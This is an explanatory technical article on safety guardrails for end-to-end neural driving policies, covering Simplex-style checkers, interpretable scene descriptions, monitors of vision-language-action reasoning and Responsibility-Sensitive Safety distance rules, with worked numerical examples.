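# Safety guardrails around end-to-end neural driving policies

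## What an end-to-end driving policy is and what a guardrail adds

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network trained as a whole to turn a car's sensor data into either a trajectory (a planned path with a speed at each point for the next few seconds) or steering and braking commands. It learns to drive, without hand-written planning rules, from recordings of human drivers and, in many current systems, from further training in simulation.

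A guardrail is any part of the car outside the policy that can limit, reject or replace what the policy proposes while the car drives. Developers add one because they cannot yet prove that a large driving network will behave acceptably in every situation it meets. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the public research and finds that it mostly offers better benchmark results, while formal verification is far behind.

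### One pedestrian, two designs

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h past a row of parked vans, and a pedestrian steps out between two of them.

For about two decades, most self-driving cars used a classical stack, which is software with separate perception, prediction and planning parts, in which engineers write the planning rules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order of work. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) record the street, and a localisation part locates the car by matching these measurements to a stored map. Perception then turns a patch of pixels and laser returns into an entry in a list, such as a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, walking towards the lane at 1.4 metres per second. Prediction extends that entry a few seconds into the future, perhaps with one path on which the person keeps walking and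 another on which they stop. Planning selects a trajectory that avoids both paths, in this case by braking. Control converts the trajectory into brake pressure.

An engineer can inspect each handover. If the car fails to slow for a pedestrian, they can check the log to see whether the pedestrian was on the list. But the handovers also lose information. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) points out that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a class label. The planner therefore can't take into account that a pedestrian is looking at a phone or running after a ball. Handovers also pass on mistakes, so if perception misreads a traffic light, every later part works from the wrong colour.

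An end-to-end policy takes the same images and outputs a trajectory that slows the car. The network must respond to the person in some way for this to happen, but the software need not contain any variable that means "pedestrian". Training adjusts all the parameters together to improve one measure of driving quality, in the simplest case how closely the output matches what a human driver did. Any visual cue that helps predict braking, including the phone and the ball, can therefore influence the output. The drawback is that when the car does not brake, there may be no list of detected objects to inspect.

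### Two designs under one name

Guan and colleagues reasonably complain that "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term. In its narrow sense it means a single network from pixels to controls. The standard example is the system NVIDIA built and described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). The network had nine layers and about 250,000 parameters, tiny by today's standards. It took images from one front camera and produced one number, the inverse of the turning radius. The team trained it on less than a hundred hours of human driving. On a typical trip in New Jersey it steered for about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. Its early layers responded to the edges of the road, although the training data had no road-edge labels. The team could not cleanly separate the layers that interpreted the images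 from those that controlled the steering.

Many later systems keep internal modules whose outputs people can interpret. UniAD, a 2023 research system, has modules for detecting objects, tracking them, mapping the road and predicting motion, followed by a planner that outputs future waypoints. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes how learned "queries" carry information between modules, so the modules can be trained jointly towards the final plan. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this family "modular end-to-end". Both designs count as end-to-end policies here because both are trained with driving itself as the objective.

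A pixels-to-steering network gives a guardrail only a steering angle to check. A network like UniAD also outputs a scene description, an interpretable list of objects, lanes and signal states that ordinary software can process. But this description may be only an auxiliary output that the network doesn't have to use when it drives, so a pedestrian can appear in the list while the trajectory runs straight through them. Guan and colleagues make the general point that correct intermediate features do not guarantee a safe final action.

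### Why developers moved

Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they wanted to avoid hand-picking features such as lane markings and guard rails, and then writing "if, then, else" rules based on them. Nebot and Berrio Perez make the same argument for industry. They say the range of road situations has no practical limit, and engineers can spend years adding heuristics for rare cases that human drivers handle intuitively. The change between 2016 and 2024 was mostly in scale. Large vehicle fleets supplied far more driving data, and networks trained on it began to cope with roadworks and odd pedestrian behaviour that nobody had programmed them to handle. By 2024 Tesla had replaced the rule-based code in its driver-assistance software with a learned policy.

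In a classical planner, an engineer can find and test the rule about giving way to pedestrians, whereas a learned policy has at best a strong tendency to give way. That tendency is weakest where training examples are scarce. Small errors can also compound, because a slightly wrong output puts the car in a position that human drivers rarely recorded, where the next output is likely to be worse. A network trained only on good human driving would let the car drift slowly off the road, so Bojarski and colleagues added artificially shifted and rotated images, with steering labels that brought the car back within two seconds. Such fixes help with the errors that developers anticipate.

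### The Simplex pattern

Control engineers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks drove cars, and most guardrails derive from their solution. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can, and a monitor selects which one acts. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

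Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the reasoning with a sorting program. The program has a fast routine that is too complex to verify and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. It runs the fast routine first, allowing it only to rearrange the list, not to add or delete items. It then checks in a single pass whether the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, it uses the slow routine. The program therefore always sorts correctly, however bad the fast routine is.

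Driving is harder to check than sorting, because no quick test shows that a steering command was the right one. Sha instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command takes effect. The monitor rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows the rest without establishing that they are right. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated new flight-control software is meant to stay within the range that a second controller, based on the well-understood control laws of the 747, can stabilise.

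Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, make "beyond recovery" precise. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is no longer safe, since no available action will prevent the crash. For a car approaching an obstacle at speed $v$, at distance $d$, with maximum braking $a$, the safe states are those that satisfy

$$v^2 \le 2ad$$

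Take the pedestrian again, and assume braking of 7 m/s² and a monitor that runs ten times a second. At 50 km/h the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. Suppose it is 15 metres from the pedestrian's path and the policy proposes to hold its speed. One tenth of a second later it would be 13.6 metres away, which is too close, so the monitor must reject the proposal now, while the current state is still fine. Braking at once stops the car with about 1.2 metres to spare. (This ignores the delay before the brakes bite, which a real monitor has to include.)

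In driving, the complex controller is the end-to-end policy. The monitor is the checker, which judges whether a proposed trajectory or command is acceptable. The fallback is the trajectory or manoeuvre the car uses after a rejection, here a hard stop. The checker's calculation does not depend on the policy's internals. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main attractions because developers can retrain the complex controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as constraining the learned controller's authority without trying to make the controller fully verifiable.

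The formula does not supply $d$. Hobbs and colleagues' most frequent example is a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. The system compares the predicted recovery path with stored terrain data, which works because mountains don't move. Pedestrians are not in any database, so a perception system has to detect them. If the checker relies on the policy's own scene description, it will miss any pedestrian the policy missed. This is a common-cause failure, in which one blind spot defeats both the policy and its checker. A guardian is a checker designed to avoid this failure by having its own perception, so it can act without relying on the policy's view of the scene.

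### Four ways to act, two ways to fail

Simplex in its original form knows one intervention, the switch. Driving systems use a wider set.

| Intervention | What the guardrail does | In the pedestrian scene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto | Rejects the proposal | Refuses the trajectory that holds 50 km/h |
| Rescore | Ranks several candidate trajectories with explicit criteria and drives the best | Picks a braking candidate that the policy had ranked third |
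| Correct | Alters the proposal just enough to meet the limits | Keeps the path and lowers the speeds along it |
| Replace | Drives a fallback from another source | Brakes hard in the lane |

After a veto, the car is still moving at nearly 14 metres per second and needs a trajectory to follow, so designers combine the veto with a replacement or let the car continue on the last trajectory that passed the check. The second option works only if that trajectory ends somewhere safe. Rescoring intervenes less, but it can only choose among the policy's candidate trajectories. If they all maintain the car's speed, even the best one hits the pedestrian.

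Correction usually involves solving a small optimisation problem. Among the commands that satisfy the safety constraints, the guardrail finds the one closest to the policy's command, $u_{\text{des}}$, which Hobbs and colleagues write as minimising $\|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2$. This is smoother than switching controllers but takes more computation. Replacement is the bluntest option and relies least on the policy. It also requires a rule for when to return control. If the guardrail does so as soon as the danger condition clears, control may switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, so some designs keep the fallback in control until the car meets a separate release condition. NVIDIA's version of replacement runs a full classical stack alongside the learned policy.

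A guardrail can fail by missing a danger or by acting when the policy's proposal was safe, which is called a false intervention. The engineers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

A false intervention is itself dangerous in traffic, because emergency braking that triggers too often raises the risk of rear-end collisions. A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so even an error rate of one in 100,000 would cause a needless intervention roughly every three hours. Loosening the thresholds makes needless interventions rarer but lets more real dangers through. Guan and colleagues describe the extremes as a car that freezes and a filter that does very little, and they ask researchers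 to report how often a safety layer intervenes and how much it reduces progress and comfort.

### Who catches what the guardrail misses

How good a guardrail has to be depends on whether a person is watching. The usual scale for driving automation, from the standards body SAE International, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that Levels 0 to 2 are driver support and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but a human supervises throughout and remains responsible. At Level 3, the system drives under set conditions and hands control back when it cannot continue. A Level 4 system, such as a Waymo robotaxi, must handle its own failures inside its permitted operating area, with no driver to take over.

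At Level 2, then, the driver is a second checker who watches the road independently and can take over. Nebot and Berrio Perez conclude that the safety case for such a system, the structured argument that it is acceptably safe, has to cover driver monitoring and the interface as well as the policy. The driver catches some errors much better than others. A supervisor has time to notice that the car is drifting into the wrong lane for a turn. With the pedestrian 15 metres away, a car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres before a driver who takes one second to react touches the brake. So even a supervised car needs an automatic guardrail for sudden events, but the guardrail can leave many slower problems to the driver, who can also override it when it intervenes needlessly.

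A Level 4 system can't rely on a human driver for help. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) treats crash avoidance at Levels 3 to 5 as part of the automated system's job, while at lower levels it can be a separate feature of the car. The guardrail, if there is one, has to cover slow errors as well as sudden ones. Its fallback also has to leave the car somewhere it can safely stay. Stopping in the lane is reasonable when a car travelling at 50 km/h encounters a pedestrian, but it is a poor choice on a motorway with traffic coming up behind.

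## Choosing what the checker reads: does it need an interpretable scene description?

In the braking rule from the pedestrian example, $v^2 \le 2ad$, the car can measure its own speed $v$ and engineers can set the braking figure $a$ in advance, but the distance $d$ has to come from perception. Most rules worth enforcing also need an input from perception. A checker needs the obstacle's position and speed to test for a collision, the edges of the drivable area to test whether the car will leave the road, and the signal's colour and the stop line's position to enforce a red light.

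### What a checker can do with the trajectory alone

Some checks need only the proposed trajectory and the car's own measurements. A checker can calculate speed, acceleration and curvature from the planned positions and times, then compare them with the car's physical limits. Suppose the policy proposes a turn with a radius of 20 metres at 50 km/h. The sideways acceleration, $v^2/r$, would be about 9.6 m/s², well above the 7 m/s² assumed earlier for hard braking, and the tyres would probably slide. A checker can reject this turn without any information about the street. It can also reject a trajectory that starts somewhere other than the car's present position, or one that requires the steering to move faster than its motor allows.

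Such limits catch a malfunctioning network, but they don't protect the pedestrian, because a trajectory that holds 50 km/h in a straight line is smooth and so passes them.

They also cannot establish whether a car is keeping to its lane. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA that outputs a short sentence describing a manoeuvre, followed by a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. In one scene the sentence described nudging left around a trash bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The two seem to contradict each other only if the lane is ignored. The lane bends right, and relative to its centre the car moved left, from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left.

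Yu and colleagues also measured how much the missing geometry matters. They had four AI models judge whether trajectories matched their sentences, first from raw waypoints alone and then with each waypoint's offset from the lane centre. All four did better with the offsets. The most accurate, Claude Opus 5.5, wrongly flagged 15 of 74 matching pairs without the offsets and 4 with them. Some of the remaining errors involved sentences about keeping a distance. The judges had no measurement of the gap to the vehicle in front, and a few inferred from mild acceleration that the gap was closing.

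A checker that enforces rules about lanes, signals or other road users needs some kind of scene description. This doesn't mean that the policy has to supply it, or that anyone has to be able to read the policy's internals.

### Five possible inputs

| What the checker reads | What it can check | What it costs | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auxiliary outputs of the policy | Collisions, lane departures and signals, for whatever is in the output | Labelled training data, little extra computing | Misses what the policy's encoder misses |
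| Readable structure in the policy's decision path | Which concepts the decision depended on; geometry only if the structure includes positions | Labelled concepts, possibly worse driving | Concepts can be false, or fit their names badly |
| A separate perception system | The same geometric rules, without relying on the policy | A second network, more computing, perhaps more sensors | Has its own missed and phantom objects; disagreements cause false interventions |
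| The policy's stated reasoning | Whether the trajectory carries out the stated manoeuvre | Text generation, plus a model to judge the match | The text can be wrong about the scene or have little to do with the trajectory |
| Internal activations or confidence | Whether the scene is unfamiliar or the policy unsure | Very little computing, some examples of failure | Gives no positions; misses confident mistakes |

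### A dark trailer and a shared encoder

Auxiliary outputs require little extra computation because they reuse features the policy already computes. The policy's encoder, the first part of the network, compresses the camera images into these learned features. One branch turns them into a trajectory, and a small extra branch can turn them into a list of objects. Tesla, among others, has described such outputs.

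Suppose a car with this design is driving at 80 km/h on an unlit road, and a dark trailer without lights is stopped in the lane 60 metres ahead. The encoder's training data included few such trailers, and the features it computes for that patch of the image resemble those for empty road. The planning branch proposes holding speed. The object branch uses the same features and outputs an empty list.

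The checker now applies the braking rule. At 22.2 metres per second, $v^2$ is 494. With nothing on the list, the checker sets $d$ to the limit of its range, say 150 metres, so $2ad$ is 2,100 and the trajectory passes. The trailer is actually 60 metres away. A little over a second later, the distance falls below 35.3 metres, the car's stopping distance, and from then on the checker should reject every proposal except braking. Instead, a checker that runs ten times a second does the arithmetic correctly with the wrong distance and approves about 27 trajectories in a row before the car hits the trailer.

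The probability that both miss the trailer is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{policy misses}) \times P(\text{checker misses} \mid \text{policy misses})$$

If the policy misses one such trailer in 10,000 and an independent checker misses one in 1,000, both miss one in 10 million. If the two share an encoder, the checker misses nearly every trailer that the policy misses, so the combined rate stays near one in 10,000. A safety case that multiplies the two error rates without showing that the errors are independent would understate the combined rate here by a factor of about a thousand.

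Auxiliary outputs still help when the planning branch fails but the encoder works. If the encoder's features represent the trailer, the object branch lists it, and the checker can reject a trajectory that runs through it.

Giving the checker its own perception network, with different training data or sensors, makes the second factor smaller. Darkness and fog can still make two camera networks fail at once, so the errors aren't fully independent. The developer also has to decide what the car does when the two descriptions disagree. If the checker always acts on its own description, every phantom object it reports can cause a false intervention.

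### What Waymo passes between the parts of its model

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a design that gives the planner rich learned features and also produces output a checker can compute with.

The design starts from a large network, the Waymo Foundation Model, which has two encoders. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar measurements over time to produce objects, semantic information and embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers with no individual names. The second encoder is a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then tuned it on driving data. It uses camera input and helps with rare situations that call for general knowledge. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Even if the lanes are physically clear, this encoder can contribute a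 signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

Both encoders feed a "world decoder". It predicts what other road users will do, produces detailed maps, generates trajectories for the car and outputs signals for validating those trajectories.

Because embeddings connect the parts, details that don't fit a box and a label can still reach the planner, and error signals can pass back from the trajectory to the encoders during training. The model also produces compact structured representations of objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road graph (the lanes and how they connect). Waymo says these allow "correctness and safety validation at inference time", while the network is driving. They also make large simulations more efficient and provide training feedback that software can verify. The cars run smaller networks with the same design, trained to reproduce the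 large model's behaviour, and a separate onboard layer checks their trajectories.

In Waymo's design, the scene description supplements the embeddings. It is less clear how well it protects against the dark trailer. Lidar supplies its own light, so an unlit trailer is much less likely to go undetected. But by Waymo's description, the objects come from the same sensor fusion encoder that informs the trajectory, so a fault there could affect both. In this account, Waymo gives no error rates for the structured representations and doesn't specify whether the validation layer has any perception of its own.

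### True of the world or faithful to the policy

People often ask for an "interpretable" driving network without saying what the interpretation is for. A geometric checker needs an accurate description of the scene. If the description lists a trailer at 60 metres, there should be a trailer at 60 metres. Whether the policy used that description doesn't affect the checker's calculation. An engineer who wants to know why the car braked needs a description that accurately reflects what the policy used, including any mistakes.

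The two do not always occur together in practice, and the best evidence comes from a real car. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (*Nature*, 2026), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional added a readable layer to a learned planner and tested it on a private track.

The original planner takes a list of objects from a perception system and scores 146 candidate trajectories. For each candidate $\tau$, an encoder $E$ combines the trajectory with a summary of the scene, $h$, into an embedding. A final layer turns the embedding into a score for how human-like the trajectory is, and the car drives the candidate with the highest score. The team had trained this planner on 80 hours of expert human driving.

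Kenny and colleagues removed the final layer and put two in its place. The first, $C$, is a classifier that converts the embedding into scores for eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second, $R'$, rates the trajectory from those concept scores and nothing else:

$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau} R'\big(C(E(h,\tau))\big)$$

They froze the rest of the network and trained the two layers together, with one objective for matching the concept labels and another for choosing the same trajectory as the original planner. They call the result a Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. Since $R'$ has no other input, the concept scores must determine the choice of trajectory, which is what they mean by "causally faithful".

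On the track, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone. The safety driver thought the cone was the cause, but the car stopped in the same place, with much the same scores, after the team removed the cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. This score helped the driver understand the car because it reflected why the car stopped, but it described the scene wrongly. A geometric checker that treated the phantom vehicle as real would have approved the needless stop, or even required one.

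A second test had the opposite result. The car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The perception system had correctly detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to take cyclists as input and chose trajectories that would have hit them. The car stopped only because a backup safety system brakes when a collision is imminent. An engineer reading the perception system's object list would have wrongly concluded that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but a checker could have used the same list to reject the trajectory.

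The drivers learned something useful from CW-Net in both cases, and later studies with more people point the same way. After seeing the explanations with video of the track tests, 8 of 9 Motional staff and 27 of 30 members of the public had a more accurate idea of why the car had acted as it did. In a further study of 99 people, who watched recordings from Las Vegas, explanations improved awareness of surprising events and had no significant effect for ordinary ones. (A human was driving in Las Vegas, with CW-Net running in the background.)

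The concepts are still often inaccurate. On held-out data, CW-Net was right only 23% of the time when it assigned a concept, although it found 77% of the true cases. It detected slow driving well but hardly detected cyclists. In *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Kenny told MIT News that causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". The guarantee is only that the scores determine the choice. With precision this low, a score often can't mean what its name suggests. Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause. It is reasonable to think the planner had matched the place to training scenes with stopped vehicles, but the test didn't prove it.

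The concepts are also too coarse for a geometric checker. A high score for "close to another vehicle" indicates that a vehicle is within three metres, but not its direction or speed.

### Does a readable layer make the car drive worse?

The usual objection to readable structure is that the planner can use only what the engineers thought to name, so it loses information that end-to-end training was supposed to preserve. Motional accepts the general point in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), which says that naively adding layers of explainability can degrade both speed and performance.

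CW-Net provides a partial answer. Its driving scores in simulation differed from the original planner's by less than 1%, a good result for such a narrow bottleneck. But the original planner was experimental, and matching it is a fairly weak test. It avoided collisions in just over 90% of runs when following a lane or slowing down, and in 81% when starting from a stop. It also read an object list, so much of the detail in the images was already lost before CW-Net was applied. Kenny and colleagues expect the method to work on end-to-end networks but haven't shown it.

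The scoring layer receives graded scores for each of 146 candidates, and small differences between those scores can carry information that the concept names don't describe. This may be another reason why the car drove as before with the bottleneck despite such poor labels, and it would mean that the layer is less readable than it looks.

The scene description can run beside the main driving path. Kenny and colleagues also built a version that kept the original scoring layer and trained the concept classifier to run in parallel from the same embeddings. They used this version in one of their track tests. It can't make the driving worse, because the driving path is unchanged. But the description is no longer guaranteed to reflect how the planner decides, because the planner doesn't depend on the concepts.

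This is usually a good tradeoff for a guardrail, because a checker doesn't need faithfulness. It can take its objects and lanes from a parallel branch, as in Waymo's design, or from a separate network. The bottleneck is worthwhile mainly for the people who debug the policy. A parallel branch on the policy's own encoder still has the dark trailer problem.

### Reading the model's stated reasoning

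Some recent policies, such as vision-language-action models (VLAs), take camera images and output a text explanation along with the trajectory. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) presents the text from Alpamayo 1.5 as an improvement to safety auditing. A checker could compare such text with the trajectory. If the text describes yielding to a pedestrian but the trajectory speeds up, the checker could detect a problem without a hand-written rule about pedestrians.

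That works only if the text describes the scene correctly. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, and had people check them. Fifty of the texts were unreliable, and 43 of those contained something the images didn't support, such as a lead vehicle that was really in the next lane. Texts about following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but those about lane changes in only 16 of 42. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre, so 74 of the 150 pairs had a reliable text and a trajectory that followed it. The team picked scenes for variety, so these are not rates for ordinary driving.

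Among the pairs with reliable text, mismatched trajectories were unsafe more often (7 of 26) than matching ones (2 of 74). The best automatic monitor, which used lane geometry from a detailed map, flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Alpamayo 1.5 produces ten plans a second, so at that false-alarm rate a guardrail that acted on every alarm would intervene needlessly about twice a second. The researchers also ran the monitors only on text that people had already judged reliable, and cars don't have that filter.

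Checking for a match also doesn't show whether the text influences the driving. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images fixed, edited the text the model had written before it generated the trajectory, and measured how far the trajectory moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to account for sensitivity to wording alone. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras, which moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories by 3.28 metres on average.

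Rewriting the stated decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the reference distance. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the text's meaning had an average effect of only about 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an effect of nearly 16%. Those two models responded more to whether there was any text than to its content.

The same team compared each model's unedited text with its own trajectory. When AutoVLA's text specified left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, the figure was 71 of 155, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. But the editing test showed that AutoVLA's text hardly affects its driving, so a high rate of agreement is no evidence that the text is the reason for the manoeuvre.

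The Alpamayo figure may be too harsh. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the sideways position of the trajectory's last point. If that measure did not account for bends in the road, it would count the nudge around the trash bin as a contradiction. The labellers of Yu and colleagues' pairs knew where the road went, and they found a match in 74% of the reliable cases.

A third test, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), examined whether models understand which parts of a scene matter. It used 7,285 questions about real street scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Most questions had two possible answers. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below chance. Models that answered better did not produce better trajectories for the altered scenes. With so few models, only a strong link would have been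 visible, but a developer would need a strong link to judge the driving by the quality of the explanation.

Developers can train a model so that its text and its trajectory agree. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) includes a reward that is positive when the model's text raises its confidence in its trajectory. This reward makes the two outputs consistent with each other but doesn't tie either to what the human driver did. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reviews such methods and notes that they measure or encourage consistency, while guaranteed constraints still come mainly from rule-based shields outside the planner.

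Perfect agreement between the text and the trajectory would not have saved the car with the trailer. A text about keeping speed because the lane is clear is consistent with a trajectory that keeps speed, even if the lane is not clear. Yu and colleagues picked a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, and 5 of them did exactly what the text described.

### Monitors that read activations or confidence

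The monitors that need the least computation don't use a scene description. Some measure how far the network's internal activations are from those it produced in training, and others use a small classifier trained to recognise the activations that come before a failure. A monitor can also estimate the policy's confidence, for example by checking whether the policy's candidate trajectories agree. Yu and colleagues mention similar monitors for robot arms, including one that checks whether successive actions are consistent.

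An alarm from such a monitor doesn't show where the problem is. It can justify slowing down or alerting a human driver, but it isn't enough to determine whether the car should brake or steer, or which side is free. The monitor also works only if the problem produces unusual values inside the policy. In the trailer example, the features resemble those of an empty road, so both the activations and the confidence would look normal.

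Yu and colleagues tested a close relative called SelfOracle, which works from the camera images. It compresses and reconstructs each image, and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor, on the theory that familiar scenes reconstruct well. They trained two versions on about 126,000 images. One flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and 16 of the 91 safe ones, and the other flagged none of the unsafe ones and 3 of the safe ones. The two versions caught one and two of the 15 hazardous cases. The samples are small, but they give little reason to rely on unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, and a policy can also drive badly in an ordinary-looking street.

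Knowing the positions of other road users doesn't help a monitor much if its rule for using them is crude. The same comparison included a simple monitor that had those positions and raised an alarm if anyone was inside the region the car could reach within two seconds, whatever path the policy had proposed. It caught 4 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and raised 33 false alarms.

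## Turning safety and traffic rules into limits a computer can enforce

A human driver can follow the rule "keep a safe distance", but a checker needs a number that it can compare with the car's speed or position. Engineers get that number partly from physics and partly from their judgement about what the rule means, which they usually apply by choosing a constant or the form of an equation.

Rule 126 of the UK Highway Code covers the gap a driver needs to stop safely if the vehicle ahead slows or stops. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns this into a required distance by multiplying the stopping distance in normal conditions by the largest of four factors, one each for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. If a wet road called for a factor of 2 and fog for 1.5, the required distance on a wet road in fog would be double the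 normal stopping distance. Multiplying by both factors would triple it instead, which is also a plausible reading of the rule.

### From the scene to the pedals

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) apply rules like this to the throttle and brake, using a guard that sits between a trained policy and the car's controls. They tested it on TransFuser v6, an end-to-end policy that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and kept the policy's parameters frozen.

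The policy's command consists of two numbers. The first, $u$, is throttle minus brake and runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle). The second, $s$, is steering and also runs from −1 to 1. The guard processes each command in three stages.

The guard first takes in four signals about the scene: the policy's detected objects, its labelled overhead map, its planned waypoints, and radar returns with range and speed. Most of these are auxiliary outputs of the policy, so the guard misses many of the things the policy misses. Radar is a partial exception because it can detect a solid object that the network doesn't recognise.

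The guard then applies five rules, each of which produces a limit on one control.

| Rule | What it depends on | What it limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision on the planned path | Gap to a solid object near the path, and its speed | Blocks throttle, then brakes if the gap is unsafe |
| Speed limit | The car's speed and the urban limit | Reduces throttle, then brakes mildly |
| Red light | Distance to the stop line, and confidence that the light is red | Brakes towards a stop |
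| Pedestrian priority | Distance to a person in or about to enter the crossing area, and the worst-case closing speed | Brakes early |
| Steering stability | The car's speed | Narrows the steering range |

Finally, the guard moves the proposed command $x_0 = [u_0, s_0]$ to the nearest command that satisfies every limit:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{C}} \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x_0\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{C} = \{x \in [-1,1]^2 : Dx \le g\}$$

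The vector $g$ holds the limits, and the matrix $D$ records which control each one applies to. This projection is the "correct" intervention from the pedestrian example. Since each rule limits only one control, the allowed commands form a rectangle, and the guard finds the one nearest the proposed command by cutting $u$ and $s$ back separately. If the limits on $u$ are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, a proposed throttle of 0.3 becomes −0.4 and the steering stays the same. The guard can only slow the car or reduce how sharply it turns, so it can't swerve to avoid something.

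### How much room to leave

The collision rule applies only to objects inside a corridor around the policy's planned path. A fixed box in front of the car would cause false interventions for parked cars at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on bends. The corridor narrows when the waypoints lead around an obstacle, so that the guard doesn't block the manoeuvre.

For an object in the corridor that is stationary or moving the same way as the car, the required gap is

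$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_{\text{ego}}^2}{2a_{\text{ego}}} - \frac{v_{\text{obs}}^2}{2a_{\text{obs}}} + v_{\text{ego}}\,\delta$$

The first term is the car's own braking distance, the second is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while it brakes, and the third is the distance the car travels before its brakes act. Take a car at 15 m/s behind another at 10 m/s. Assume the rear car brakes at 5 m/s², the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the delay is 0.5 seconds. The required gap is

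$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 5} - \frac{10^2}{2 \times 8} + 15 \times 0.5 = 22.5 - 6.25 + 7.5 = 23.75 \text{ metres}$$

The braking figures are pessimistic because they are set low for the guard's own car and high for the other car. If both cars braked at 8 m/s², about 15.3 metres would be enough. For an oncoming object, the guard uses the closing speed and leaves out any braking by the other vehicle. The same settings require 75 metres for an oncoming car travelling at 10 m/s.

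The formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is meant to express the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematical terms. It aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, because no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it. RSS formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

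Their original distance formula is stricter than the guard's, because it assumes that the rear car may still be accelerating during its response time $\rho$:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max}}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration, $a_{\text{brake}}$ is the braking it can reliably achieve, and $a_{\text{max}}$ is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the rear car in the example can accelerate at 3 m/s², the required gap rises from 23.75 to about 28.9 metres. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues omit the acceleration term, which is partly justified because their guard blocks throttle whenever an object on the path isn't clearly pulling away.

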